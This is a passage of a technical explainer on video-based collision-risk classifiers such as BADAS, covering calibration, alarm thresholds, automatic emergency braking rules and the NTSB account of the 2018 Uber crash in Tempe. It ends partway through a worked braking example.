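Strickland and colleagues trained their network on about 4,500 samples. Much of the later research added specialised parts. *Observe Before You Alert* (2026) lists three-dimensional scene models based on depth, attention to particular moments, and networks guided by where human drivers look. BADAS (2025) instead starts with V-JEPA 2, Meta's general video model. In pretraining, the software hides parts of a video and the network predicts the features of the hidden parts from the visible ones. This needs no labels, and a network can't do it well without representing how things move.

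BADAS cuts 16 frames into 2,048 blocks, each covering 16 by 16 pixels and 2 frames. Each block becomes a token, a list of 1,024 numbers. A transformer then updates the tokens through 24 layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention gives every token a weighted mixture of information from all the others, with more weight on those that match it best. Attention can pass information directly from a token showing the van's bumper a second ago to one showing it now, whereas an LSTM has to carry that information forward frame by frame.

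To get from 2,048 tokens to one score, BADAS uses 12 learned queries. If $X$ is the table of tokens, $Q$ the table of queries and $D$ the length of a token, the weights are

$$A = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QX^{\top}}{\sqrt{D}}\right),$$

where softmax makes each query's weights positive and makes them add up to 1. Each query thus produces its own weighted summary of the clip, compressed to 64 numbers. A small network turns the resulting 768 numbers into the risk score.

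Goldshmidt and colleagues tested which parts of this matter. When they froze V-JEPA 2's weights and trained only a simple output layer, average precision was 0.707. Fine-tuning, which means continuing to train all the weights on dashcam clips, raised it to 0.928. Adding the 12 queries and the larger output network raised it only to 0.939. They also tested the effect of pretraining on a 22-million-weight model for BADAS-2.0. On a test of rare situations, the model's average precision was 0.693 when they trained it from random weights and 0.974 when they first pretrained it on 2.25 million unlabelled dashcam videos.

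On Nexar's test clips, the BADAS version trained on 1,500 public videos scored 0.86, and the version trained on 40,000 videos scored 0.91. A forward-collision warning program scored 0.58. The *BADAS* paper presents this program as a stand-in for commercial systems, but the program is an open-source project that uses only a camera to find vehicles and lanes, and warns when something is too close. Production cars typically combine a camera with radar, so the comparison doesn't show how well their systems perform.

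BADAS-2.0, released in April 2026, was trained on about 178,500 labelled videos. To find them, Goldshmidt and colleagues ran the first BADAS model over millions of unlabelled drives and had people review the clips with high scores. They added confident false alarms back into the training data as negatives. On Nexar's test clips, the share of harmless clips that set off an alarm fell from 10.9% to 4.6%. Animals remain the hardest group in the test of rare situations. The model raised an alarm before 79% of the events with animals, compared with 91% of all events. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because an animal may run into the road with almost no warning.

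The latest version, BADAS-3.0, came out in November 2026. Besides producing the risk score, it estimates the vehicle's speed, recent path and possible future paths. Goldshmidt and colleagues compared it with earlier versions and with general models that handle both video and language. All figures are average precision, and guessing would score about 0.5 on the Nexar clips.

| Model | Weights | Nexar, one window per clip | Nexar, sliding window | Rare situations |
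|---|---|---|---|---|
| BADAS-3.0 | 1 billion | 0.949 | 0.892 | 0.995 |
| BADAS-2.0 | 300 million | 0.940 | 0.876 | 0.994 |
| BADAS-2.0-Flash-Lite | 22 million | 0.933 | 0.867 | 0.984 |
| BADAS-1.0 | 300 million | 0.925 | 0.861 | 0.960 |
| Cosmos-Reason2, fine-tuned | 2 billion | 0.889 | 0.773 | 0.941 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, fine-tuned | undisclosed | 0.706 | 0.638 | 0.795 |
| Qwen3-VL | 2 billion | 0.705 | 0.641 | 0.672 |
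| Cosmos-Reason2 | 2 billion | 0.694 | 0.667 | 0.755 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | undisclosed | 0.538 | 0.518 | 0.665 |

Every model does worse when it scores overlapping windows across each clip, presumably because a harmless clip then has more chances to produce a high score. A classifier in a car runs continuously, so the sliding-window figures are closer to real use.

BADAS-3.0's lead over BADAS-2.0 is small, and the two are not independent. The developers trained the new risk score largely by distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's scores. If $r$ is the collision label, $q$ is BADAS-2.0's score and $\hat p$ is the new model's score, the penalty is

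$$(1-\lambda)\,\text{CE}(\hat p, r) + \lambda\,\text{CE}(\hat p, q),$$

where CE is cross-entropy. They used $\lambda = 0.5$ at first, then 0.9, and finally 1, at which point the labels no longer counted. The new model may therefore have inherited some of the old one's systematic mistakes. Distillation also makes small models practical: BADAS-2.0-Flash-Lite, which learned from BADAS-2.0, takes 5.9 milliseconds per window on Jetson Thor, a computer small enough for a vehicle, compared with 41 for the full model.

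Much of the computation in such networks is repetitive. Zhou fine-tuned another pretrained video transformer, VideoMAEv2, on 316 Nexar videos and compared its tokens. In the later layers, summaries of neighbouring moments were nearly identical, with a similarity of up to 0.97 (1 means the same direction), while tokens from different parts of the image at the same moment had a similarity of only about 0.3. Merging similar tokens across time halved the computation and cut the time per clip from 12.7 to 7.2 milliseconds, while mean average precision fell from 0.748 to 0.744. Switching off half the units in another part of the network kept most of the ranking but shrank the scores, so an alarm threshold chosen for the full model would not suit the reduced one.

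### Video-language models

The general models in the table are video-language models, which take in images and text and produce text. A developer can still get a risk score from one by asking a yes-or-no question about a collision. If the model assigns log-probabilities $\ell_A$ to "yes" and $\ell_B$ to "no", the score is

$$\hat p = \frac{e^{\ell_A}}{e^{\ell_A}+e^{\ell_B}}.$$

Goldshmidt and colleagues computed risk scores from the output probabilities of NVIDIA's Cosmos-Reason2. Before fine-tuning, its scores for collisions peaked at around 0.53, below the 0.75 alarm threshold they used elsewhere. Gemini did not give access to these probabilities, so they asked it for a number between 0 and 1 and averaged three answers. The comparison probably understates what the best general models can do now, because the developers of BADAS ran it on their own data and Gemini 2.5 Pro is a 2025 model.

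The October 2026 benchmark *From Perception to Prediction and Intervention* includes newer ones. It tests 12 models on Nexar accident videos, among other tasks. The model receives one frame per second and must either stay silent or output a warning. A single warning at time $t$, when the right moment was $\tau$, scores

$$100\,e^{-0.05\,|t-\tau|},$$

and repeated warnings lower the score. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna did best with 74.6 out of 100, followed by Qwen3-VL-8B with 68.8. MMDuet2, a model built to speak up without being asked, scored 0. When early warnings got no credit, GPT-5.6-Luna fell to 56.4 and Qwen3-VL-8B to 29.2, so a large part of Qwen's score came from warning too soon.

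This scoring is lenient for driving, since a warning five seconds off still gets 78 points. When GPT-5.6-Luna warned at or after the right moment, its median delay was 2.5 seconds. The average time from alert to event in Nexar's data is only 1.6 seconds, so many of those warnings must have come after the collision. The benchmark also does not measure false alarms on safe drives, because all the accident videos contain a hazard.

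One frame per second is also a very low rate for a car at 20 m/s, which travels 20 m between frames. Yet doubling the rate lowered the score of the smaller Qwen3-VL-4B from 41.8 to 30.0. After further training that included 600 accident examples, the same model scored 87.6, ahead of GPT-5.6-Luna, but only 32.9 without credit for early warnings. General models can evidently learn to recognise developing danger, but these results give no reason to trust their timing in the last two seconds.

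### Graph models

A graph model starts from tracked objects instead of pixels. Each road user is a node with values such as position, speed and size. An edge connects two road users that may affect each other and can store their distance or closing speed. *Towards Vision Zero* (2025) describes graphs that relate vehicles, pedestrians and infrastructure in both space and time.

The network updates each node using its neighbours. In a simple version, node $i$ with features $h_i$ becomes

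$$h_i' = \sigma\Big(W h_i + \sum_j a_{ij}\, U h_j\Big),$$

where $W$ and $U$ are learned weights, $a_{ij}$ is the importance of neighbour $j$, and $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function. Suppose the van ahead is braking and another car is alongside the ego vehicle on the left. After one update, the ego vehicle's node contains information about both. After two, it can also reflect how the car on the left is reacting to the van. A final layer pools the nodes into a score for the whole scene, as in *hia-gat*, or reads the score from the ego vehicle's node.

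Because the input contains no scenery, the network cannot learn to associate crashes with a certain kind of sky or street. It also has no access to anything the perception software leaves out. A ladder in the road has no node if the detector does not recognise it, and turned front wheels do not affect the score unless the features include wheel angle. It is unclear how graph models compare with BADAS, because Goldshmidt and colleagues left them out of their comparison for lack of public code.

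### Does the score depend on the hazard?

A network can score well by relying on something that merely tends to accompany collisions in its data. For example, if positive clips always ended at a certain point in the video and negative clips did not, the network could separate them by position alone. Zhou guarded against this by giving each harmless video a made-up event time and cutting its clips the same way.

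One way to check for shortcuts is to map the network's attention. Goldshmidt and colleagues turned attention weights into heatmaps for 1,894 clips in which annotators had drawn a box around the danger. The peak of BADAS-2.0's heatmap fell inside the box in 52% of clips, compared with 72% for the smaller BADAS-2.0-Flash and 11.5% for a random point. This is good evidence that the networks respond to the region of the hazard far more than chance would explain, although nearly half of BADAS-2.0's peaks fell outside the box. Attention weights are also an indirect measure, because a token can receive a lot of attention and have little effect on the score. BADAS-2.0-Flash detected slightly fewer events in advance than BADAS-2.0, even though its attention peaked on the hazard more often.

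Zhou used linear probes, which are simple models trained to recover a known quantity from a layer's features, to examine the network. The probes were best at telling whether the view ahead was expanding, as it does when an object approaches, or contracting when they used a middle layer, with an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.88. They were best at recovering the collision label from the last layer, with an AUC of 0.81. The network therefore represents approach, but Zhou points out that a probe cannot show whether the classifier uses that information. Another result suggests that it does so imperfectly, since the full model's AUC was about 0.79 overall but only 0.64 when the harmless clips were hard ones with a lot of movement. Part of the score probably reflects how much is moving, whether or not anything is about to hit the car.

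Another weakness is that models can learn what the aftermath of a crash looks like, which does not help prevent it. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) shows its model and a rival both warning only after a truck's position had visibly changed. In another case, the colliding vehicle was out of view, and the score rose once the accident had left a vehicle at an odd angle. The model also raised a false alarm when a car moved off at a green light while the car in front of it stayed still.

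Some tests do not settle whether a model has learned real signs of danger or quirks of its dataset. *Eyes on the Road, Mind Beyond Vision* (2025) trained its model on half the data and withheld some observations during testing, reasoning that performance would drop more if the model relied on such quirks. Its average precision fell by 8%, which the paper took as confirmation that the model had learned real signs of danger. But a rival model's average precision fell by only 3%, and a shortcut present throughout the dataset would also be present in half of it.

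A network trained on dashcam recordings could learn to detect the driver's braking instead of the hazard. A human driver who notices danger brakes, so the front of the car dips and the road goes by more slowly. Many of Nexar's positive test clips end half a second before the event, by which time the driver has often reacted. But Nexar's normal clips also come from cameras triggered by hard braking or acceleration, which should weaken the link between braking and danger, though it may not remove it. A classifier that relied on this cue would do well on recordings and then fail in a driverless car that had not yet started to brake.

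The most direct way to test what a risk score responds to is to remove the hazard and leave everything else the same. If the score stayed high after a pedestrian or van was removed from a simulated scene, it would have to be responding to something else. For BADAS-3.0, Goldshmidt and colleagues built 356 pairs of simulated scenes that differ only in whether the hazard is present. They also paired 89 real incidents with an earlier part of the same recording, before the danger was visible. They used these pairs to test planned paths, not the risk score.

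## When to warn or brake: probability, false alarms and thresholds

The right threshold for an alarm depends on how likely a collision is at a given risk score, how much harm it would do, and the benefits and drawbacks of the response. A classifier estimates only the likelihood, and its raw score can misstate that likelihood by a factor of a thousand.

### Calibration

Calibration means that scores match frequencies. In symbols,

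$$P(C=1 \mid \hat p = s) = s \quad \text{for every } s.$$

To check this, a developer sorts the scores into bins and compares the average score in each bin with the share of collisions. Suppose 2,000 moments have scores close to 0.1 and 40 of them lead to a collision. The share is 0.02, so scores in that bin are five times too high. A common summary is the expected calibration error,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\bar s_b - f_b\right|,$$

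where bin $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $N$ moments, $\bar s_b$ is their average score and $f_b$ is the share that lead to a collision. This figure is a poor guide when collisions are rare. Nearly all moments of ordinary driving fall into the lowest bin, where the score and the share are both close to zero. The total can therefore look excellent while the few high scores, which are the ones that trigger the brakes, are badly wrong.

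A calibrated classifier can be useless. If one moment in 10,000 leads to a collision, a classifier that always outputs 0.0001 is perfectly calibrated but never distinguishes a dangerous moment from a safe one.

Small probabilities take a lot of data to check. To confirm to within about 10% that moments scored 0.002 lead to a collision one time in 500, a developer needs roughly 100 collisions, and so about 50,000 moments with that score. The number needed is even higher because neighbouring moments from the same drive are nearly copies of each other. Nexar's test set has 1,344 clips, which is far too few for this check.

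### Correcting scores learned from half-positive data

Half of Nexar's public clips are positive, and a model trained on such data learns that collisions are common. Bayes' theorem gives the size of the distortion. If $\pi$ is the base rate, meaning the share of all moments that lead to a collision, then for an observation $o$

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{P(o \mid C=1)}{P(o \mid C=0)} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

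The first factor on the right, the likelihood ratio, compares how often such an observation occurs before a collision and at other times. In half-positive data the second factor is 1. A score of 0.9 then means only that the observation is nine times as common before collisions as otherwise. If one moment in 10,000 on real roads leads to a collision, the odds are 9 × 1/9,999, a probability of about 0.09%. In general, a score $p$ from half-positive data becomes

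$$p_{\text{road}} = \frac{p\,\pi}{p\,\pi + (1-p)(1-\pi)}.$$

| Score from half-positive training | Probability at a base rate of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01% |
| 0.75 | 0.03% |
| 0.9 | 0.09% |
| 0.99 | 0.98% |
| 0.999 | 9.1% |

The correction amounts to subtracting the same number, here 9.2, from every logit. This does not change the order of the scores, so the area under the ROC curve does not reveal the problem.

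The formula assumes that the positive clips resemble real collisions and that the negative clips resemble ordinary driving. Nexar's negatives do not, because cameras saved them after hard braking or sudden acceleration. Ordinary driving should produce fewer high scores than these clips, so a high score on the road is stronger evidence of danger than the formula assumes, and the corrected probability will probably be too low. This problem is worse for BADAS-2.0, whose negatives were deliberately chosen to include confident false alarms. The base rate must also cover the same events as the positive labels, so a model trained on collisions and near-collisions needs their combined rate, which is much higher than the rate of collisions alone.

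Recalibrating on recordings of ordinary drives is safer. In Platt scaling, the developer keeps the network as it is and replaces $p$ by

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(az+b)}},$$

where $z$ is the logit, and $a$ and $b$ are chosen to fit the new data. Fitting two numbers takes far fewer collisions than training a network. But the recordings still have to contain some collisions, and the developer has to know how much rarer they are on the road than in the recordings. The result is also an average over all the driving in the data. A score that is right on average may be too low in heavy rain and too high on an empty motorway.

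### One window in 10,000

Suppose a classifier scores one window of video per second, and one window in 10,000 precedes a collision. The classifier flags 95% of the windows that precede a collision and 1% of the others. On a test set where half the windows precede a collision, about 99% of its alarms would be correct.

In a million windows on the road, 100 precede a collision, and the classifier flags 95 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900, which is 9,999 false alarms. Its precision is

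$$\frac{95}{95 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.0094,$$

so about 0.9% of its alarms are right. An hour of driving contains 3,600 windows, which gives about 36 false alarms an hour.

This example still overstates how often collisions occur, because at one window in 10,000 a driver would face an imminent collision every three hours. For a driver who spends an hour a day on the road and crashes once in ten years, the base rate is about one in 4.4 million if the three windows before the crash count as positive. At that rate, only about one alarm in 46,000 would be right. A rate of one in 10,000 is more realistic for a classifier applied only to moments that a simpler test has already selected, such as the harsh driving events that Bianconcini and colleagues collected.

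Raising recall from 95% to 100% in the original example would increase precision only to 0.99%. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%, or one false alarm in roughly three hours. The classifier's performance on ordinary driving therefore matters more than its performance on collisions, but collision datasets contain little ordinary driving.

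A driver would probably notice fewer than 36 separate alarms an hour, since false alarms cluster. A lorry with an odd reflection may trigger false alarms in ten windows in a row, which the driver experiences as one long alarm. Clustering also makes it less useful to wait for a second alarm before acting. If errors in successive windows were independent, requiring two alarms in a row would cut the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.01%. But the same reflection is still there a second later, so the real gain is smaller. Waiting also uses up distance, so the ego vehicle has to brake harder. It needs 1.7 m/s² of braking when it is 30 m behind the van, 2.5 m/s² after waiting one second, and 5 m/s² after waiting two.

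### The threshold for acting

Whether 36 false alarms an hour are too many depends on what happens at each one. Let $p$ be the calibrated probability of a collision if the system does nothing, $L$ the loss from a collision, $c$ the cost of intervening, and $e$ the share of collisions that the intervention averts. Doing nothing has an expected loss of $pL$. Intervening costs $c$ for certain and leaves a share $1-e$ of the collisions, so its expected loss is $c + p(1-e)L$. Intervening is better when

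$$c + p(1-e)L < pL, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{c}{eL}.$$

With $c = 1$, $L = 1{,}000$ and $e = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.2%, far below the 50% that maximizes accuracy in classifying clips. If a model is trained on data that is half positive and used where the base rate is one in 10,000, a true probability of 0.2% corresponds to a raw score of about 0.95. Applying the 0.2% threshold to the raw scores would make the car brake almost all the time.

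By this rule, the classifier with 0.9% precision is worth having. Responding to all its alarms in a million windows does about 10,100 units of harm but averts half of 95 collisions, which prevents 47,500 units. Low precision is therefore a weaker objection to a warning system than it first appears. If each intervention does 20 units of harm instead of 1, because it requires hard braking with traffic close behind, the threshold rises to 4%, and responding to every alarm does more harm than good.

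Most cars can respond in more than one way, each with its own values of $c$ and $e$. The net gain from a response is $p\,e\,L - c$, and the best response has the largest net gain. The numbers below are invented for illustration, with $L = 1{,}000$.

| Response | Cost $c$ | Share averted $e$ | Better than doing nothing above | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.03% | from 0.03% to 0.45% |
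| Gentle braking | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2% | from 0.45% to 4.75% |
| Full braking | 20 | 0.9 | 2.2% | above 4.75% |

Here gentle braking beats doing nothing above 0.2%, but a warning is better still until the probability reaches 0.45%.

The classifier does not output $c$ or $e$, so someone has to supply them. $e$ depends on the manoeuvre, when it begins and the road. When the ego vehicle is 8 m behind the van and closing at 10 m/s, it needs to brake at about 6.3 m/s² to avoid hitting it. Full braking averts nearly all such collisions on a dry road but almost none on ice, even though the probability of a collision if nobody reacts is the same in both cases.

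The simple rule also treats every collision as equally bad. A more general version replaces $eL$ with the expected reduction in harm, including the reduction when a collision still happens but at a lower speed.

### How cars stage the response

Production cars use a sequence much like the one in the table. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) describes it in its May 2024 rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*. Forward collision warning alerts the driver with a sound, a light or a vibration but does not apply the brakes. If the driver does not respond, crash-imminent braking applies them. If the driver brakes too lightly, dynamic brake support adds force. The three functions together are usually called automatic emergency braking (AEB).

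Timing, as well as the consequences of a false alarm, is a reason to warn before braking. A car that closes at speed $\Delta v$ and brakes at $a$ can wait until the time to collision is $\Delta v/2a$, which is 1.25 seconds at a closing speed of 20 m/s and a deceleration of 8 m/s². A human driver needs time to react and usually brakes less hard. If the driver takes one second to react and brakes at 6 m/s², the warning must come at least 2.7 seconds before the collision. The car therefore has to warn while the outcome is still uncertain, but it can delay braking until the danger is clearer. At twice the closing speed, automatic braking has to start 2.5 seconds ahead, when the danger is less clear.

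According to NHTSA, the warning system measures the distance to an object and its speed, and warns if the combination means that a collision may be imminent. A car with a camera typically uses a trained network to find the object. The usual design thus combines learned perception with a fixed rule for the alarm, and the rule does not need a collision probability.

Research systems often keep the same division. *Interaction-aware Lane-Changing Early Warning System in Congested Traffic* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) uses a graph network to predict the paths of all the vehicles around a car that is changing lanes. The software then draws a rectangle around each vehicle, lengthens the rear vehicle's rectangle by the distance it covers in 0.6 seconds (6 m at 10 m/s), and warns if two rectangles overlap at any predicted moment. The procedure uses no probabilities, so a developer could not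 apply the rule $p > c/(eL)$ directly. The 0.6-second buffer acts as the threshold, and a longer buffer would give earlier warnings and more false ones.

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) prevents many crashes. NHTSA cites estimates by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, that AEB reduces front-to-rear crashes by 50% and that the pedestrian version reduces pedestrian crashes by 25 to 27%. In 2025, PARTS, a data-sharing partnership between carmakers and NHTSA, reported a similar 49% reduction in front-to-rear crashes but only a 9% reduction in frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles.

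Each of these percentages is the share of crashes in which the system reacts, multiplied by the share of those it averts. Only the second factor is the $e$ of the threshold rule. If AEB reacts before 80% of front-to-rear crashes and reduces the total by 50%, $e$ is about 0.63. The low pedestrian figures could come from failing to detect people or from braking too late, and crash totals alone are not enough to distinguish the two.

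### What false alarms do to drivers

A warning prevents a collision only if the driver responds, so its $e$ depends on trust. *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response to imperfect collision warning systems* (Lees and Lee, 2007) compared two kinds of unneeded alarm in a driving simulator. Alarms with no cause that drivers could see reduced their trust and their response to later warnings. Both increased when the alarm came from a situation that looked potentially dangerous but turned out to be harmless, such as a car ahead braking and then turning off.

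The harm done by false alarms depends on their cause as well as their number. This puts classifiers that work directly on video at a disadvantage. When a simple rule about distance and speed gives a false alarm, there is usually a car ahead that explains it, but a network may be responding to a pattern that no driver would notice.

Loss of trust also raises the threshold. In the earlier example, $e = 0.5$ and the threshold is 0.2%. If drivers start ignoring most alarms and $e$ falls to 0.05, the threshold rises to 2%, and a system with 0.9% precision is no longer worth using. A developer who lowers the threshold to catch more collisions may therefore prevent fewer, because drivers may start ignoring the alarms. The values of $c$ and $e$ have to come from drivers who have used the system for months, since a driver who hears its first alarm in a test has no reason yet to ignore it.

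Automatic braking works whether or not the driver trusts it, but its mistakes are more dangerous than false warnings because unneeded braking can cause a rear-end crash. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into unexpected braking in about 416,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars after receiving 354 complaints in nine months.

### The American and UN rules

NHTSA's 2024 rule created Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 (FMVSS 127), which will require automatic emergency braking (AEB) on new cars and other new vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds (4,536 kg). *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, the current text in the online federal regulations (eCFR), requires the warning and the brakes to work at 10 to 145 km/h for a vehicle ahead and at 10 to 73 km/h for a pedestrian.

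The track tests cover a narrower range. In one, the car approaches a stationary dummy vehicle at up to 80 km/h and must stop on its own before touching it. In others, the dummy moves at 20 km/h or brakes in front of the car. At speeds up to 100 km/h, a driver or robot presses the brake pedal one second after the warning, and the system must add any further braking needed.

The hardest test may be one in which both vehicles travel at 80 km/h, as little as 12 m apart, and the one in front brakes at up to 0.5 g (half the acceleration of gravity). If the car behind can brake at 9 m/s², it must start braking within about 1.5 seconds after the vehicle in front does to avoid a collision.

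FMVSS 127 sets no probability threshold and does not define when a collision is "imminent". Carmakers petitioned for a definition, but NHTSA declined in its November 2024 response, saying that the word has its plain meaning. The agency added that the standard requires the car to avoid touching the target but does not prescribe when or how hard it must brake. Manufacturers therefore choose their own thresholds.

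Two tests check for unneeded braking. In one, the car drives over a steel plate of the kind used to cover holes during roadwork, 2.4 by 3.7 m and 25 mm thick, which radar can mistake for an obstacle. In the other, the car passes between two stationary vehicles outside its path, according to *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview*, a page by the test-equipment maker 4activeSystems. In both tests, the system must add less than 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) to the driver's own braking.

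These tests catch two well-known errors but give almost no information about how often a car brakes for no reason. If a country's cars drove 100 million hours a day and each braked hard for no reason once in 1,000 hours, there would be 100,000 such events every day, yet a car with that error rate would almost certainly pass both tests. Measuring the rate requires a very large amount of ordinary driving.

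The collision tests, by contrast, put constant pressure on manufacturers to make their cars brake early. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' association, asked NHTSA to accept five successes in seven runs and to allow contact at up to 10 km/h. It cited tests of three vehicles in which the time to collision at the start of braking varied by at least 0.15 seconds, during which a car at 80 km/h travels 3.3 m. NHTSA refused both requests. Because a car must pass every run, its manufacturer has to set the braking threshold early enough to allow for this variation, so on the road the car brakes on weaker evidence of a collision.

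NHTSA replied that the requirements were practicable. One car it had tested met them and cost less than the average new car. In an IIHS test at 70 km/h against a stationary vehicle, the share of cars that avoided the target in every run rose from 10% in model year 2023 to 56% in model year 2024. The Alliance objected that even NHTSA's best car had hit the target in some runs of the hardest test. NHTSA also rejected a request for a switch that lets drivers turn the system off. This keeps AEB working for everyone, but it also removes a useful sign that the system annoys drivers, which is usually the case when they switch it off.

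UN Regulation 152, which applies in the European Union and many other countries, specifies the response in more detail. Once the system detects an imminent collision, it must demand a deceleration of at least 5 m/s². For a car ahead, the warning should normally come at least 0.8 seconds before emergency braking. The required operating range is 10 to 60 km/h, much narrower than in FMVSS 127. The regulation also requires manufacturers to avoid automatic braking where a driver would see no danger of a collision, but it sets no maximum rate for such errors.

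Manufacturers were due to comply with FMVSS 127 by September 2029. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the date to September 2031, with a further year for small manufacturers. *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, its press release, describes the extension as already made, but the proposal is still open to public comment. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests, model year 2025 cars did not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in poor light. NHTSA also asked for data on false-positive braking and its dangers.

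*Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the proposal "an unnecessary delay". The group finds the delay hard to reconcile with the government's efforts to speed up the use of driverless cars, which also rely on automatic braking.

Nearly all new American cars already have AEB, so the dispute is about how well it must work. According to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), 20 manufacturers have fulfilled a voluntary promise to fit it to nearly all vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds. That promise covers low-speed braking, but NHTSA found that the vast majority of deaths and injuries occur in crashes above 40 km/h.

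### The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

Shortly before 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle, a Volvo XC90 with Uber's experimental automated driving system, was travelling at about 70 km/h. A human operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the software did.

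| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object | stationary | none |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary | none |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane | none |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and unknown object | alternates between stationary and along the next lane | none |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary | none |
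| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane | none |
| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's lane | plan to steer around her |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | braking suppressed for one second |
| 0.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | alarm and plan to slow gradually |

The sensors detected her in good time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It discarded her earlier positions every time the classification changed, so it could not determine that she was moving sideways. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

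Uber's software determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to treat any situation requiring braking harder than 7 m/s², or a change in deceleration faster than 5 m/s³, as an emergency. In an emergency, the software held back braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. During that second, the software could check whether the hazard was real and look for another path, or the operator could take over. Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began.

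After the delay, the software was designed to brake hard only if this would prevent the collision completely. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually. In Tempe, the alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator, who had been streaming a television show on her phone, had looked up about a second before impact. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h), and braked only afterwards.

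Based on the speeds in the NTSB report, the car was about 22 m from the point of impact when the one-second delay began. Stopping in that distance required braking at about 8.4 m/s², which was more than the software's limit of 7 but less than the 9 m/s² that police found the car could achieve on that road. If the software had braked at once within its own limits, the car would still have hit her at roughly 56 km/h, because the software let the braking force build up only slowly. With the faster build-up that Uber permitted after the crash, 20 m/s³, the speed would have been about 37 km/h. These rough estimates ignore any lag in the brakes, but they suggest that the limit on build-up mattered at least as much as the delay. A collision at 37 km/h has about 65% less energy than one at 63 km/h, but the software's rule against braking that would only soften an impact took no account of this reduction.

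The 4.4 seconds lost before the delay mattered more than the delay itself. When the classification of an object on a dark road changes between "vehicle", "unknown" and "bicycle", its path is uncertain. Even a small probability that it is crossing would exceed a threshold of 0.2%, and gentle braking does little harm. Braking at only 2 m/s² from 3.9 seconds before the impact would have brought the car to the same place about a second later, at roughly 37 km/h, giving the woman an extra second to walk clear. Uber's software instead treated her as outside the car's path until she was partly in its lane, when only an extreme response was left.

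The Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking could have acted in the meantime, but they switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies had judged the two systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. In its own later simulation, which assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, Volvo found that its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before the impact and braked 1.4 seconds before it. The car would have avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at less than 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three. A track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, supports the general result. A standard XC90 either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down a great deal before hitting it.

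The NTSB accepted that a short delay can be reasonable in an experimental system that is bound to make mistakes. It criticized Uber for combining the delay with a ban on braking to soften an impact, when Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own protection. That left only the operator, who had spent about a third of the drive looking down. In terms of the threshold rule, Uber avoided the consequences of false alarms by choosing a response whose $e$ was close to zero whenever the operator was distracted.

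Uber later removed the delay, allowed braking that only reduces the severity of a crash, and kept Volvo's systems switched on. It reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph (40 km/h) on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. A car can stop in a much shorter distance at that speed, so the software can wait longer for better evidence before it has to brake. The result therefore shows little about how many false alarms the same change would have caused at 45 mph, the speed Uber had been testing at in Tempe.

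## Why a warning does not determine a manoeuvre

In Tempe, Uber's software determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before the impact. Rules that engineers had written beforehand then determined what the car did. Any collision-risk classifier, however accurate, needs something like these rules to turn a warning into a manoeuvre.

1. The classifier estimates the chance of a collision given the observation and the way the recorded drivers went on to act. If $\pi(a \mid o)$ is the share of drivers who took action $a$ after observation $o$, the score approximates

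$$P(C=1 \mid o) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid o)\,P(C=1 \mid o, a).$$

2. A controller has to compare actions. It needs a separate figure for braking at 3 m/s², braking at 8 m/s², steering left and so on, so that it can pick the one with the lowest expected harm.
3. The sum runs over all the actions, so the total no longer depends on any one of them. Whichever action the controller is considering, the score is the same, and it ranks them all equally.
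4. The manoeuvre must therefore come from something else, such as a response that the designer fixed in advance, a planner that scores candidate actions, or a control barrier function that limits which actions are allowed.

The classifier's single output number does not indicate whether the left lane is free, although the video may well show that it is and the network's inner layers may even represent this.

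### Two obstacles at 20 m/s

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s on a dry road and can brake at 8 m/s² without delay. In one scene, a stationary obstacle is 30 m ahead and a car is alongside in the next lane. In the other, the obstacle is 20 m ahead but the next lane is free.

| Action | Obstacle at 30 m, next lane occupied | Obstacle at 20 m, next lane free |
|---|---|---|
| Hold course | hits the obstacle at 20 m/s after 1.5 s | hits the obstacle at 20 m/s after 1.0 s |
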